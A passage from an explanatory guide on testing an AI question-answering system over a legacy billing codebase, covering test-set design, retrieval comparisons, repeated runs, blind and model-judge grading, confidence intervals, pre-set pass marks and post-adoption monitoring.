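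A company may not have enough tickets. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, which describes a pilot in Singapore, reports that historical data was scarce in most cases. One tester instead used a model to generate questions from the source document. This method is quick, but a model given NIGHTBILL's files would be unlikely to generate a question about the rerun rule, because the rule appears in none of them.

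The test therefore needs some questions that the records can't answer. Tickets that somebody closed only after phoning a retired programmer are a good source. Suppose the team collects 100 questions, of which the records can answer 80. The other 20 include why NIGHTBILL skips status code 7 and whether an operator may rerun it tonight. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, so 100 is reasonable for a billing system.

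If 5 per cent of real tickets are unanswerable, a test set with 20 per cent unanswerable questions overstates their share. The team should report results for the two groups separately and weight each by its share of real tickets in any overall figure. If the system gets 72 of 80 answerable questions right (90 per cent) and 8 of 20 unanswerable ones (40 per cent), its unweighted score is 80 per cent. The weighted score is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 40 = 87.5 per cent.

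Experts then write the answers before anyone runs the system, because a fluent wrong answer could influence them. Each entry lists the facts a correct answer must contain, the passages that support them, and any known trap. For the fee limit, the entry would give $75, cite the line of code, and mark $50 as wrong. For status code 7, the system should state that the program skips these accounts and that the files give no reason, then refer the question to a person.

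Two experts should write the answer-key entries independently and then settle their differences. Mistakes in answer keys are common even in well-known tests. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. With those tasks removed, the agents' accuracy rose significantly.

### Step 3: Run the same questions under five conditions

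Chen and colleagues' experiment on library documentation is a good model for this step, and the team can make similar comparisons with its own files:

| Comparison | What a large difference indicates |
|---|---|
| Normal retrieval and no retrieval | The system is getting its answers from the company's files, rather than from general knowledge or guesses |
| Oracle retrieval and normal retrieval | The search is missing passages that the model needs, or burying them among others |
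| A perfect score and oracle retrieval | The model misreads the right passages, or the experts' passages aren't sufficient |
| Normal retrieval and documents removed | The answers depend on those documents |
| Normal retrieval and documents aged | The model relies on outdated text even when current code is available |

Suppose the system answers 12 of the 80 answerable questions correctly with no retrieval, 52 with normal retrieval and 68 with oracle retrieval. Better search could gain roughly 16 questions, and the 12 that the system still misses with oracle retrieval need a stronger model or better documentation. A better embedding model would be worth buying in this case, but not if oracle retrieval had reached only 54, because better search could then gain only about 2 questions.

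To simulate missing documentation, the team deletes the passages that the experts listed for each question. If nothing else in the files supports the answer, the correct response becomes that the files don't contain it, and the share of confident wrong answers measures how often the model fails to detect a gap. The team also has to delete cached search results and generated summaries, which would otherwise still supply the deleted text to the model.

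To simulate outdated documents, the team restores older versions from its change history and leaves the code unchanged. The 2011 guide's fee limit is already out of date, so the team corrects it to $75 and checks whether the answer improves. A separate run with an old copy of the code in the index would test the effect of a stale index. An agent that searches live files needs to be tested under the same conditions, set up in copies of the folder.

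### Step 4: Repeat the runs and grade blind

The same system can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on another. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, turning off the random choice of words where a model allowed it. Results still varied between runs, and consistency remained low even for the newest models.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, with 20 runs of each. The table gives results for two of them:

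| Model | Average success in a single run | At least one success in 20 | Success in all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | – | 47.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 succeeded 20 times in a row on nearly half of the tasks. If every run had had an independent 66.5 per cent chance of success, it would have done so on only about 0.03 per cent of them, so it was dependable on some tasks and poor on others. Many failed runs also ended after valid actions without reporting an error.

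Published scores sometimes use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the usual estimate from *N* runs with *c* successes, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*:

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

Suppose the system gets the fee limit right in two of five runs. Its pass@3 is 1 − 1/10, or 90 per cent, but a programmer who asks once has a 40 per cent chance of a correct answer. Pass@k is relevant only if something, such as a test suite, can identify the successful attempt.

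Repeated runs also help diagnose failures. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves always, sometimes and never. When the system never answers a NIGHTBILL question correctly, a necessary passage is probably missing, while a question it sometimes answers correctly may only need more consistent search. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) found a persistent weakness in 11 of 13 agents, which never got all three attempts right on one type of task.

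Asking 20 questions five times gives 100 answers but not 100 independent pieces of evidence, so extra runs can't replace extra questions. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in experiments on how models play strategic games, accounting for repeated trials widened the margins of error for individual models by a median factor of 4.1. A sensible compromise is to run all 100 questions once under each diagnostic condition and five times under normal retrieval. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests adding runs where results vary or mistakes have greater consequences.

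Before grading, someone outside the team mixes the answers from all five conditions and removes the labels. The graders, who should not include anyone who built the index, mark each answer as right, a visible failure (the system declines or reports an error) or a silent failure. Silent failures need their own count because most of the hand-off breakdowns that Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues found ended in a confident wrong answer.

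Four diagnostic conditions and five normal runs produce 900 answers, which is a lot for two busy experts. A model judge can take most of them, but its raw scores can mislead. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found in simulations that they produced false differences between systems even when the judge agreed closely with people. The remedy is to have experts grade a random sample and use it to correct the judge:

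corrected rate = judge's pass rate on all answers + (experts' pass rate − judge's pass rate on the sample)

For example, a judge passes 85 per cent of 300 answers to different questions. In a random sample of 50 of these answers, the judge passes 43 (86 per cent) and the experts pass 39 (78 per cent). The judge's pass rate is about 8 points too high, so the corrected rate is 77 per cent. Arawjo's software uses a more refined version of this formula and does not calculate anything from fewer than 15 expert grades.

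### What 100 questions can establish

The questions are a sample of everything people might ask, so the score is only an estimate. A 95 per cent confidence interval shows how far off it might be. If the team repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a share *p* of right answers among *n* questions, the Wilson interval is:

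[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Three tests with the same score can therefore support very different conclusions:

| Right answers | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 27 of 30 | 90% | 74–97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83–94% |
| 360 of 400 | 90% | 87–93% |

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one for small tests. Arawjo's simulations also favoured Wilson for tests with fewer than 100 items. The more familiar method, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives intervals that are too narrow. If a system gets all 20 questions right, this method gives an interval of zero width, as if the team were certain that the system never fails.

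The formula assumes the questions are independent. If 40 of the 100 concern the record layout in ACCTREC, one missing chunk could make the system fail most of them, and the true uncertainty would be larger than the table shows. Spreading the questions across programs and topics reduces this problem.

A test that finds no silent failures only sets an upper limit on their rate, and that limit depends on the number of trials. If the true rate were 5 per cent, the chance of seeing no silent failures in 60 trials would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. Sixty trials without a silent failure therefore exclude only rates above about 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Excluding a rate of 1 per cent takes about 300 such trials, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 4.9 per cent.

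Long tasks need higher reliability at each step. Suppose an agent has to find the right program, find the record layout, work out the rule, edit the code and test the result. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). To reach 90 per cent overall, each step would have to succeed about 98 per cent of the time. In practice an agent may recover from an early mistake, or one mistake may cause the next, so the team should score whole tasks instead of multiplying scores for the steps.

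### Comparing two versions on the same questions

The team will often want to know whether a change, such as adding keyword search, has helped. It should run both versions on the same questions and look at the ones where they differ. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't show which is better. Suppose the old version gets 70 of 100 right and the new one gets 80. That result could arise in either of these ways:

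| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 66 | 55 |
| Only the new version right | 14 | 25 |
| Only the old version right | 4 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 5 |
| 95% interval for the improvement | 1 to 18 points | −3 to 22 points |

In case A, the new version is very probably better. In case B, the two versions disagree so often that a lead of ten questions could be due to chance, and the new version gets 15 questions wrong that the old version got right. The team should read those 15 answers before switching, whatever the total scores.

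The intervals use the Bonett–Price method. If *g* is the number of questions that only the new version gets right, and *l* the number that only the old one does, then:

d = (g − l)/(n + 2)

interval = d ± 1.96 × √{[(g + l + 2)/(n + 2) − d²]/(n + 2)}

Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method for paired comparisons. Arawjo later compared it with Bonett–Price in simulations and found Bonett–Price more dependable in the worst cases and much faster. The same calculation works for the comparisons in step 3, such as oracle against normal retrieval.

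### Step 5: Set the pass mark before seeing the results

The team should write down the pass mark before the first run, and the person who would face the consequences of an error should sign it. Otherwise, after months of work on the system, the team will be tempted to accept whatever score it gets.

The break-even rates from step 1 supply the mark for silent failures. The team approves a use only if a system at the break-even rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of doing so well. For a test with 100 questions, that gives:

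| Use | Break-even rate | Most silent failures allowed in 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the file to open first | 50% | 41 |
| Explaining a rule to a programmer | 5% | 1 |
| Changing billing code without review | 1% | The test is too small; about 300 trials with none would be necessary |

The test includes extra unanswerable questions, so it will probably produce more silent failures than ordinary use. This makes the limits somewhat strict, which is safer for billing. For the third use, an executable check like the one in Mistral's Fortran migration may take less work than grading 300 trials.

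A system that declines every question would pass this test, so the team also needs a minimum for right answers. It might require the lower end of the Wilson interval for explaining rules to be at least 80 per cent. A score of 90 out of 100 would pass, because the lower end would be 83 per cent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* also sets its minimums before the runs and keeps them separate, so a good score on one measure can't make up for a bad one on another.

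Some errors are too serious to be judged by a pass rate. IMDA describes Litmus, a Singapore government testing tool that by default requires 95 per cent of responses to be safe. For the most consequential cases, such as advice that could mislead citizens, a single failure calls for investigation whatever the overall score. On NIGHTBILL, telling an operator on the last night of a quarter that a rerun is fine would be such a failure.

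If the result just misses the pass threshold, the team can add questions. It should decide how many in advance, because adding them until the system passes will eventually let a bad system through. If the team improves the system after a failure, it needs new questions for the next test, since the old ones guided the improvement.

### Monitoring after adoption

A trial lasts a few weeks, so it can miss problems that take longer to appear. For example, a trial in February would not cover a quarter-end, when the rerun rule matters. Many of the company's documents will also be at their best during a trial, because somebody has just collected and cleaned them.

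Any later change to the code can make a document, an index or the answer key out of date. If a programmer raises the fee limit from $75 to $90 and the key still says $75, a system that correctly answers $90 will be marked wrong. The programmer who changes a rule should therefore update the matching test question in the same change. For a related reason, Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time, because reliability can decline unnoticed as the system's surroundings change.

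When the model version changes, the team should rerun the full set of questions and compare the two versions question by question. A higher average score doesn't guarantee more consistent answers. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. If a supplier hosts the model, the team should record the exact version used for each result and avoid settings that upgrade the model automatically.

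During a trial, programmers know the system is new and check its answers. After 50 good answers in a row, many will probably stop checking. A test of the system can't measure this change, but the team can watch for it by logging how often people open the files that an answer cites. In a training session, the team could also show programmers an answer that gives the old $50 limit and count how many check it.

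To track silent failures, an expert can grade 20 randomly chosen answers from real use each month. If the expert finds none in three months, or 60 answers, that is enough to rule out a rate above about 5 per cent, as long as the model and the index have changed little.

If the logs show that reviewers now approve changes to NIGHTBILL without opening the code, the company is in effect changing billing code without review. The system has not passed a test for that use, so the company should restore the review or run the larger test.
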